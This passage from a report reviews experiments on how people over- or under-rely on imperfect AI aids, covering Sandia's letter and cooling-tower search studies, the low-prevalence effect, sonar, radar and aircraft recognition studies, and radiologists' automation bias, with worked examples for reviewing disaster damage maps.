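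The volunteer check of damage flags in Venezuela in 2026 was much larger than Morrison's experiment. Sharma reports in *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* that 600 volunteers took part over four days. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM) had trained its own damage classifier on xBD, the dataset that supplied Morrison's images. HOTOSM explains that it left radar-based flags out of the volunteers' task because people can hardly confirm changes in radar signals from photographs.

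Sharma warns that several volunteers can make the same mistake and that conflicting votes are hard to resolve. He does not report how many wrong flags the volunteers confirmed, so the exercise gives no rate of over-reliance. The team could estimate one by visiting a random sample of the flagged areas and counting how many of the intact ones the volunteers had confirmed as damaged. HOTOSM describes a workflow for field validation, which could include this count.

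Another study, *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), tested an AI assistant for drone triage in disasters. Participants felt that the assistant reduced their workload, and they gave it an average trust rating of 4.64, with most ratings between 4 and 5. The study reports results for workload, trust and clarity of communication, but not how often participants caught the assistant's mistakes. High trust and a lighter workload would be good if the assistant was usually right, but they could also mean that participants were checking less.

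Manzini and colleagues found the same pattern in student labels for images from crewed aircraft as for satellite images. The final committee kept 83.0% of individual reviewers' changes, but also changed 13.5% of the labels that reviewers had left alone. Those reviewers' main error was failing to change labels, whereas Morrison's participants often changed a correct answer after seeing bad advice.

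## Visual search experiments: missed targets and false alarms

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, have used simpler images to compare how people handle false alarms and missed targets, which Morrison's experiment could not do. They work on nuclear safeguards, the international inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material or hiding facilities. Inspectors search large numbers of satellite images, photographs and surveillance recordings. Software could mark objects of interest for them, and the Sandia team wanted to know what happens when it marks the wrong object or none at all.

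### Finding a T among Ls

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five online experiments using a task long used in psychology. Each image shows ten grey letter shapes on a cloudy background. In 60% of the images, one shape is a T, which has a perfectly centred crossbar. All the other shapes are Ls, which have an off-centre crossbar. Participants click "present" or "absent" for each of 120 images and are not told whether they were right.

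Without help, people judged 79% of the images correctly, according to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. They were right about 90% of the images with no T but only 72% of those with one. (The journal article gives 80% overall.)

The team then added blue boxes and told new participants that a machine-learning algorithm had drawn them around anything it classified as a T. The team had actually placed the boxes itself to set the aid's accuracy at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%. The aid made three kinds of error equally often. It boxed an L in an image with no T (a false alarm), drew no box in an image with a T (a miss), or boxed an L when there was a T elsewhere in the image.

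Scores rose from 87% with the 50% aid to 97% with the 95% aid. Even the 50% aid seemed to help, but the comparison with unaided workers is not quite fair, because the 208 people who had the aid held a "master" qualification for reliable work on the website and the 37 who worked without it were not required to hold one. In three later experiments, the team again used ordinary workers, who scored between 80% and 91% with a 70% aid and between 91% and 95% with a 90% aid. A good aid clearly helped them, but a poor one may have helped little, and the team never tested the 50% aid on this group.

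### Fewer errors, and a smaller share caught

The table shows what happened to the aid's false alarms and misses in the experiment with the better-qualified workers. The fourth row is calculated from the three above it.

| | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses each person saw | 12 of each | 8 of each | 4 of each |
| False alarms caught | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Misses caught | 66% | 67% | 52% |
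| False alarms and misses left uncaught | about 4.8 | about 2.9 | about 2.4 |
| All images judged correctly | 91% | 93% | 96% |

People caught 80% of these errors with the 70% aid and about 70% with the 90% aid. They still let through half as many with the 90% aid, because it made only a third as many. The average person with the 70% aid overlooked four of the twelve Ts it missed. Someone who caught none of the 90% aid's four misses would have overlooked about as many Ts.

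The better aid therefore gives better results overall, but not for every target. People without an aid found about 74% of the Ts, while people using the 90% aid found only 52% of the Ts that it had missed. On a damage map, reviewers would similarly be more likely to miss the few damaged houses that the classifier had labelled intact. The occupants of those houses might have been better off if someone had read the image without any labels.

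When the aid was good, people's own searching added little to their scores. A person who never looked at the letters and answered "present" whenever there was a box would have scored 80% with the 70% aid, 87% with the 80% aid, 93% with the 90% aid and 97% with the 95% aid. These scores exceed the aid's accuracy because "present" is still correct when the box is around the wrong letter but there is a T elsewhere. Participants beat this rule by 11 points with the 70% aid but only matched it with the 95% aid. In the last two experiments, ordinary workers scored 86–89% with the 80% aid and 91–94% with the 90% aid, about the same as they would have scored by following the rule.

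The evidence that people caught a smaller share of misses with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid is mixed. Gastelum and colleagues write that two experiments showed this drop, but the journal article is more cautious, and the downward trend in the second of these experiments was not statistically significant. The article gives the share of misses caught in eleven versions of the task, which differ in their mix of errors or their instructions. The share was lower with the 90% aid in five versions, higher in five, and the same in one. Some of these figures are noisy because they rest on only four misses per person.

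The evidence for a gap between false alarms and misses is much stronger. The article reports 30 conditions in which people saw both, and in every one they caught a larger share of the false alarms than of the misses. Outside the experiment in the table, participants caught between 19% and 51% of the Ts that the aid had missed, depending on the condition, and usually fewer than half.

### Why misses are harder to catch

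A person can identify a false alarm by looking at the letter inside the box, but to find a missed target they have to search the whole image with no cue that a target is there.

Response times suggest that people fail in different ways on the two kinds of error. People answered faster when they accepted a false alarm than when they caught one, so they had probably not looked closely inside the box. When the aid had missed a T, those who overlooked it took about as long as those who found it, so they seem to have searched and failed. Telling reviewers to be less trusting might fix the first problem, but it would help less when they are already searching.

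Whether people accepted false alarms also depended partly on the person. In the version where every error was a false alarm, most people caught nearly all of them. But in groups of roughly 30, five people accepted all or nearly all of the false alarms with the 70% aid, and eleven did so with the 90% aid. An agency that looks only at the average catch rate could miss a few reviewers who approve everything. It could find them by giving everyone some labels it knows to be wrong.

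A box may also draw attention away from the rest of an image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search* (2016) describes a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues in which trainee radiologists looked briefly at chest X-rays with one area circled. The circles did not indicate whether a tumour was present. The trainees judged the circled areas better but found fewer of the tumours outside them.

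Matzen and colleagues tried to correct this with instructions. When they told people that correctly identifying the images without a T mattered most, people searched the unboxed images harder and caught 42% of the misses on average across the three aids, compared with 26% for people told to judge all the images correctly. People warned that the aid might miss Ts, and that this was the most concerning error, caught about 31%, which was not a significant improvement on other warnings about the aid. Giving people a specific task to do on the unboxed images seems to have helped. For a damage map, the equivalent instruction would be "confirm that each building labelled intact is intact", which is more specific than "watch out for missed damage".

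Over-trust explains only some of the errors people let through. At the end of the experiment in the table, the team asked participants how often the aid had been right. Ninety-eight guessed too low, 68 guessed correctly and 42 guessed too high. Among those with the 50% aid, people who guessed too high had judged 67% of the wrongly marked images correctly, compared with 85% for those who guessed right. This doesn't show that trust caused the lapses, because people who miss the aid's errors will naturally think it is good. Nearly half of all participants underestimated the aid, so a low opinion of it does not guarantee that someone will find what it missed.

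### Cooling towers, novices and experts

Because anyone can recognise a T, the team switched to photographs to test something closer to an inspector's work. People looked for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide concrete towers with a narrow waist that stand beside many power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The aid was right 80% of the time.

Online workers, whom the team calls novices, gained the most when the aid correctly marked a tower. But when it missed a tower or raised a false alarm, they did worse than with no aid. With the letters, by contrast, false alarms had lowered accuracy only when the aid was most accurate (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*). The team suspects that novices were unsure what counted as a cooling tower and deferred to the box. Reviewers can tell whether a box is correct only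 if they can recognise what is inside it.

The team also tested a few nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia. Correct markings helped them, and wrong ones did not make them perform worse than they did without an aid. Gastelum and colleagues describe this as a small case study, and a test of so few people can easily fail to show a harm that exists. They also expect specialists to behave more like novices when judging unfamiliar equipment. A structural engineer who knows collapsed walls from the street might do the same when judging roofs in a satellite image.

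Searching for building damage is more like searching for cooling towers than for letters, and may be harder than either because the damage categories are vague. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) compares the two Sandia tasks and recommends testing an aid's errors in the setting where people will use it, especially when the target is ill-defined. Volunteers who check damage flags may not catch false alarms as easily as people catch a boxed L.

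### Rare targets

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated airport baggage screening task. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a breast-screening study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, professional readers missed some cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same cancers when half did.

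Improving an aid makes its misses rarer, so the low-prevalence effect could explain why people might catch fewer of them. In the experiment with the better-qualified workers, every version had 48 images without a box. Of these, 20 (42%) contained a T with the 50% aid, compared with only two (4%) with the 95% aid. Participants with the best aid were therefore searching the unboxed images for something rare, even though most of the images they saw contained a T.

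In the invented town, 10% of all buildings are damaged, but only 2.3% of the unflagged ones are. A reviewer checking the unflagged buildings is therefore working at a prevalence at which laboratory searchers miss many targets. On the Jamaican maps, the prevalence among unflagged buildings was several times higher.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. They distinguished targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily, so the true effect could be smaller than the average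 across these studies.

The effect was stronger when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. Reviewers of damage maps hardly ever get such feedback. The Sandia participants got none either, which may partly explain why their catch rate did not fall consistently as misses became rarer.

Without feedback, people can err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into two categories. As one category became rare, they began to count borderline items as belonging to it. Deciding whether a stained roof has minor damage is a similar task, so someone reviewing images of a nearly intact town might start to see damage in marks they would have ignored after a worse storm. Both kinds of drift are plausible, and nobody appears to have tested which one affects damage reviewers.

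Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including pairing up searchers and making people respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and giving feedback on those, but it also increased false alarms. When people have an aid, the order of work may matter more. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer rare cancers if they searched each image before seeing the aid's marks, with no increase in false alarms.

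### How far this applies to a damage map

In the search experiments, a T without a box is one unmarked shape among ten. A damaged house that the classifier has missed is easier to locate, because it still has an outline and a "no damage" label. Wolfe et al. (2024) distinguish errors in which people never look near the target from errors in which they look at it but fail to recognise it. Outlines can prevent the first kind, but only if the reviewer opens every building.

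In practice, reviewers may end up searching the list of buildings instead of the image. In the invented town, a reviewer finds errors in about one in three of the flagged buildings they open, but in only one in 44 of the unflagged ones. The practitioners in Florida who largely ignored "clear" road labels skipped the less rewarding part of that search. A reviewer who doesn't open a building misses any error in it, just as a person who doesn't search part of an image misses a T there.

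Reviewers still have to do some searching within each outline. They can confirm a damage flag by finding one hole in the roof, but to confirm that a house is undamaged, they have to examine the whole roof. This difference should be greatest for minor damage, because reviewers can recognize a destroyed house at a glance. A house with no outline is like the unboxed T, because reviewers have no label to check.

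Reviewers might catch a larger or smaller share of misses than the Sandia participants did. The Sandia team designed its simulated errors so that missed Ts were no harder to see than marked ones, but a real classifier's misses vary in how easy they are to see. When a coarse image blurs a broken roof, the reviewer is likely to miss it too. Guo and colleagues found that classifiers also often miss a flattened house on an intact street. A person who looked at such a house would almost certainly notice the damage, so the main obstacle is getting someone to look.

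The participants also had little reason to try hard, because they earned two dollars whatever they scored. Matzen and colleagues call this a major limitation. A reviewer who knows that people may be trapped would presumably take more care, but may also be tired and have thousands of buildings to check. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers would correct a damage map. The finding most likely to carry over is that people catch false alarms more readily than misses, because false alarms take less looking to find.

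### Should a classifier raise more false alarms?

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting a safeguards model to flag more readily, so that it misses fewer targets, even though it will raise more false alarms. They argue that people can deal with the extra false alarms and that an analyst who finds something suspicious will normally ask a colleague to look at it. They add that too many false alarms would make users ignore the model.

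The advice suits damage maps in one respect, because if people check only the flagged buildings, nobody will look at a doubtful one unless it is flagged.

The Sandia experiments support the advice only in part. When the aid was 90% accurate, people caught 50% of the false alarms if these made up a third of the aid's errors, and 89% if they made up two thirds. The share of misses they caught also rose, from 26% to 44%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Frequent false alarms may have kept people alert. With the 70% accurate aid, the same change improved neither rate.

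In those experiments, each extra false alarm replaced one miss. With a real classifier, preventing one miss usually adds more than one false alarm when most buildings are intact. Suppose the team in the invented town lowers the threshold, so that recall rises from 80% to 90% and specificity falls from 95% to 85%. The map then flags 10 more damaged buildings and 90 more intact ones, and precision drops from 64% to 40%.

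Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on how many correct flags the reviewer then dismisses. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct flags on the original map, 76 of the 80 damaged buildings keep their flags. On the new map, the reviewer can dismiss up to about 15% of the correct flags and still keep as many. Above that rate, fewer damaged buildings keep their flags than on the original map.

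The Sandia participants with the 50% aid did not become dismissive of its boxes, although fewer than half (32 of 72) contained a T. They judged about 99% of the correctly marked images correctly. But checking a box took them only a moment, and they had nothing else to do. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people had to track a target while an alarm system monitored something else. Frequent false alarms did more harm than frequent misses, because people lost time checking each alarm and made more mistakes when the alarm was right. A field commander who gets alerts while directing crews is more like Dixon's participants, while a reviewer with a map open and no other duties is more like Sandia's.

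The lower threshold therefore makes most sense if someone checks the flagged buildings on the image before anyone travels. Checking the 90 extra false alarms would take 15 minutes at ten seconds a building. If the flags went straight to field teams, those false alarms could lead to 90 wasted visits, and after enough of those the teams might reasonably stop going.

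## Target recognition studies: ignoring or following an aid

Field teams that stop responding to a map's flags after too many wasted visits will also ignore the correct flags. Psychologists have studied this under-reliance by having people look for objects in images with the help of an imperfect aid. The objects are mostly military and none are damaged buildings, so the percentages do not carry over to damage maps. The studies are more useful for understanding what may cause under-trust, because the researchers varied what people knew about the aid.

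### After the aid makes a mistake

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University. The students looked at photographs of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some received advice from an automated aid and others from a person.

In general the students preferred to rely on themselves. When asked, they rated automated aids above human ones, yet during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that a machine will always be right. People who expect this rate the machine highly at first, but a single mistake counts heavily against it. They expect a colleague to overlook a soldier now and then, so they judge the colleague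 less harshly for the same mistake.

If this explanation is right, the same belief can lead to over-trust at one time and under-trust at another. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by the same group, describes three more studies of the soldier task that fit this idea. Students at first trusted the aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew a reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

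Explaining an aid's errors may have this effect when the aid is poor because people can learn why it goes wrong without learning how often. The Texas group had sensible explanations for its road classifier's false alarms at the 2026 exercise, but most of the flagged road was intact. A reviewer who heard only the explanations might have trusted the classifier too much.

How much trust people lose after an aid makes an error also depends on the error's consequences. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, they chose between two images, received a recommendation from an aid, chose again and rated their trust in the aid. An error by the aid lowered trust more if the person's final choice was also wrong. It lowered trust slightly more if the person's first choice had been right, though the evidence for this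 was marginal.

Without feedback, reviewers of damage maps mostly learn of the classifier errors they can spot themselves, such as an intact road in shadow marked as blocked. A few such errors could persuade a reviewer that the classifier is worse than a person at everything, even if it classifies blurred roofs more accurately. None of these studies tested this on damage images. The Louisiana officials who said they would drop virtual inspections were also reacting to bad results, although people had made those errors.

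### Willingness to report and ability to tell apart

A person who marks more targets may have become better at recognising them or just more willing to say "target", and signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how damaged each roof looks, on a numerical scale. Intact roofs average 0 and damaged ones average 2. Within each group the impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some intact roofs look worse than some damaged ones. The reviewer labels a roof "damaged" if the impression is above a threshold. The table applies this to a reviewer working without a classifier in the invented town with 100 damaged and 900 intact buildings.

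| Distance between the two averages | Threshold | Damaged buildings found | Intact buildings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84 | 143 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 278 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 60 |

In the first three rows the reviewer sees the roofs equally well. With a lower threshold, the reviewer finds more damage but also raises more false alarms. In the last row the reviewer tells the two kinds of roof apart better, perhaps because the image is sharper, and finds 93 damaged buildings with only 60 false alarms.

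The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d prime"). Researchers often call it sensitivity, which is confusing because that word also means recall. They calculate it from the hit rate, which is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of intact buildings wrongly flagged:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

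Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. At a threshold of 1.0, the reviewer's hit rate is 84% and false-alarm rate is 16%, which convert to 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2 and the response bias is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the rates to 93% and 31%, which convert to 1.5 and −0.5, so *d′* is still 2 but the response bias is −0.5. A negative bias means the reviewer reports targets readily, and a positive bias means the reviewer is reluctant to report them.

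### Telling people the false-alarm rate

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) used these two measures to test whether people use an aid better when they know how often it raises false alarms. Seventy people from a university community, none of them trained sonar operators, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

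Every participant used two versions of the aid. Both were correct on 83% of images, but made different mistakes. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| In 100 images, 50 of them with a mine | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines | 11 | 5 |
| Rectangles around a real mine | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |

One group learned before each block of images which version of the aid it was getting and that version's false-alarm rate. The other group knew only that the aid was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could be changed.

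People who had not been told the rate reported mines more readily when the aid did. Their response bias was 1.12 with the first version and 1.01 with the second. This shift is the opposite of what one would expect if frequent false alarms simply made people ignore an aid. The informed group's bias did not differ significantly between the two versions (1.12 and 1.09). Knocton and colleagues think this group behaved more appropriately, because mines were equally common in both blocks and people had no reason to report them more often in one.

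The informed group also trusted the aid more, but this was not clearly an improvement, because the aid brought no benefit. Knowing the rate did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell mines from other objects. After some practice, participants working alone judged 84% of the images correctly. With the aid they scored 81% and 82%, slightly less than the 83% they would have got by copying it every time. Their *d′* with the second version was significantly lower than in the later block without an aid.

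The wording of the announcement may also have contributed to the informed group's higher trust. Participants were told to expect a false alarm in 24% or 12% of the trials, but these rates applied only to the images without a mine, which made up half the total. Anyone who took the announcement literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced, and may have trusted the aid more because it did better than expected. The experiment did not test this.

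A false-alarm rate is easy to misread even when it is worded correctly. The invented town's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 5%, yet 36% of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who hears "5% false alarms" may expect nearly every flag to be right and then lose trust in the classifier after opening ten of them. A reviewer who was given the classifier's precision instead would know that 64% of its flags are right. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing whether people rely on an aid more appropriately when they know its precision.

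### Telling analysts how many marks are right

In an earlier study, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) told participants the aid's precision. The participants were 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force who interpret radar images, which look quite unlike photographs and are hard to read. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and the analysts marked the ones they believed were targets.

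In some blocks, an aid had drawn red rectangles around objects. The analysts knew what share of the rectangles in each of these blocks marked real targets (80%, 50% or 33%). Each aided block had an unaided counterpart made from mirror images of the same scenes, so the researchers could compare each analyst's results with and without the aid.

| Rectangles around real targets | Real targets marked, without aid → with aid | Other objects marked, without aid → with aid |
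|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

The analysts marked more targets and more of the wrong objects with the best aid, and fewer of both with the worst. This looks like moving between the first three rows of the roof example. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on the change in *d′*. Setter and colleagues conclude that reliability changed the analysts' threshold for marking an object but not their ability to tell targets from other objects.

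The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. Average *d′* ranged from about 1.1 to 1.8, and the averages with and without the aid differed by 0.06 to 0.25. With 12 analysts and 12 images in each block, the study could easily have missed a modest change in ability.

Analysts found fewer targets with the 33% aid than without it, even though they knew exactly how poor it was. They may have dismissed correct rectangles, which would be under-reliance, or become more cautious about every object in the image. The published rates do not separate marked objects from unmarked ones, so both explanations are possible. Either way, withholding a bad damage map, as the Texas group did at Dekle Beach, may be safer than releasing it with an honest warning about its error rate.

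#### A separate threshold for flagged buildings

Moving the threshold for a whole image only trades missed targets for false alarms. Setter and colleagues suggest that an aid could help more by giving its confidence in each object. The analyst could then accept weaker evidence where the aid was confident, which should raise the hit rate without raising false alarms as much.

A simple version needs only the flags. Suppose the reviewer with a *d′* of 2 uses the invented town's classifier, which flags 80 of the damaged buildings and 45 of the intact ones. The reviewer now applies a threshold of 0.5 to flagged buildings and 2.0 to unflagged ones.

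| | One threshold of 1.0 | 0.5 if flagged, 2.0 if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings found among the 80 flagged | 67 | 75 |
| Damaged buildings found among the 20 unflagged | 17 | 10 |
| False alarms in the finished map | 143 | 33 |

The second reviewer finds one more damaged building in total and raises 110 fewer false alarms. But this reviewer also overlooks ten of the damaged houses that the classifier missed, which is half of them, while the first would have overlooked three. Using the classifier well involves some over-reliance, and the people in those ten houses bear the consequences.

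The example assumes the reviewer and the classifier make independent mistakes. If both misread the same blurred roof, the gain will be smaller. People also tend to use good aids less efficiently than they could. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found that people with an aid that was right 93% of the time performed worse than signal detection theory predicts for an ideal user.

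### Cadets and the public

Setter's analysts were experienced, but the study had no novices to compare them with. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants saw drawings of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, and made the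 recommendation right or wrong at random.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which all the features were visible enough for people to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Person switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Person did not switch to a right recommendation | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

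The percentages appear to be shares of all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the groups very probably differed.

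#### Right advice that people already agreed with

Kahn and colleagues count the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The figures probably cannot support that conclusion. If about half the recommendations were right, as the design implies, roughly one person in ten in each group switched after right advice, but anyone whose first answer was already correct had no reason to switch.

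The number of rounds in the table is consistent with the researchers having counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the person and the AI agreed. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group's accuracy stayed the same in the easier rounds, about 199 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and 414 of the public's 718 would be cases of agreement. These estimates are rough because accuracy may have changed after practice, but they suggest that much of the apparent aversion comes from how the rounds were counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

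#### Training or skill

To explain why cadets followed less wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues point to military education and training with AI. The cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge and experience of AI, at 0.41 against 0.25. They also paid attention to how the adviser had been described. Across all advisers, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public switched about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, but cadets switch much less than the public in both.)

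The cadets' reliance on testing was sensible as a general rule, but it could not help them here because a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. They relied on a description they could not check, as reviewers of a damage map do when they accept a developer's accuracy figure from earlier disasters.

Skill at the task is a simpler explanation for the difference between the groups. The public scored 52% in practice, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, which suggests that many of them could hardly identify the aircraft. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also found no significant link between knowledge of AI and following wrong advice, which counts against AI training as the explanation.

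The groups differed in more than training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the public. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove training was the cause. General trust in AI was similar, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, so a trust questionnaire would hardly have predicted that one group would follow wrong advice half as often as the other.

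### A fixed leaning or a response to circumstances

Over-trust and under-trust in these studies seem to be responses to experience and instruction rather than fixed leanings. In Setter's study, the same 12 analysts became more willing to mark targets with one aid and less willing with another. The students in the soldier studies went from trusting the aid to distrusting it after seeing errors, but an explanation prevented this change. In the sonar task, people who did not know the false-alarm rate adjusted their judgements to follow the aid.

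People's decisions to follow or ignore an aid often did not match its accuracy. An explanation increased reliance on bad aids as well as good ones, and the word "tested" influenced cadets when it carried no information. Telling people more about an aid can correct under-trust, but if done carelessly it can just as easily cause over-trust.

The evidence is less clear on whether people treat a machine differently from a person. Dzindolet's student participants neglected automated aids more than human ones, but neither group in the aircraft study switched significantly more or less for an AI than for a human analyst. The results may differ because the aircraft study gave no feedback during the rounds with advice, so fewer participants noticed the machine failing. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people in an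 X-ray screening task advice from a person and a machine at once, and the participants often disregarded both. That looks more like self-confidence than aversion to algorithms, and the same could be true of radiologists who underuse AI predictions.

People may rely less on their own judgment in map review than they did in the aircraft study. Participants in that study had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which gives people a position to defend. Map reviewers usually don't have to commit first. Neither did the analysts or the sonar participants, whose reliance on the aid changed readily with what it did or what they had heard about it.

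The rates that participants were given in these studies were also almost entirely about false alarms. None of these experiments told people how often the aid missed targets, which a reviewer of a map like the one of St. Elizabeth would most need to know.

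## Radiologists reading images with AI

Unlike most people in the search and target experiments, radiologists read images for a living. They train for years, and many already work with AI advice. Researchers can often find out later what a radiologist missed, because an overlooked tumour usually grows until the patient or a doctor notices it. One randomised trial in radiology had more than 100,000 participants, whereas Morrison's experiment gave 60 people advice on damage labels.

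The main findings appear to conflict. In one experiment, radiologists were mostly wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in another they gave too little weight to an accurate AI. But in a Swedish screening programme, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it, and did much less reading.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) according to how suspicious the images look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category attributed to a fictitious AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

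| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 15 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 14 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 11.5 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the first percentage holds for the 28 mammograms with a correct suggestion. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have made 12 errors, and the two less experienced groups made more than that. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as copying, because they corrected about 5.5 wrong suggestions but rejected about five correct ones.

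Experience helped, particularly when the suggestion was more alarming than the truth. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of how far such suggestions pulled their ratings, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. But even the very experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

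The gap between 82.3% and 45.5% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. If a very experienced radiologist would have rated 65% correctly alone, right suggestions added about 17 points and wrong ones took away about 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the suggestions were simulated.

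A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have an unaided comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

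Judging from the figures, each group had only three readers, so this result is weak evidence of complete protection. The task may also have made the error easier to catch. An expert can examine the one artery marked on a scan and recognise a harmless variation, whereas a suggested category for a whole mammogram is harder to check.

Experts may have more trouble when the AI wrongly clears an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. In Sandia's letter task, by contrast, people who missed an unboxed T had apparently searched for it. A damaged house labelled "no damage" may be more like the mammogram, because the reviewer knows where to look but the label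 gives them a reason not to look closely.

Dratsch suggested several remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Software could show the probability of each output, users could learn how the system reasons, and employers could ensure that readers feel accountable for their decisions. Another group tested how radiologists use probabilities, and the results were not very encouraging.

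### An accurate AI that did not help on average

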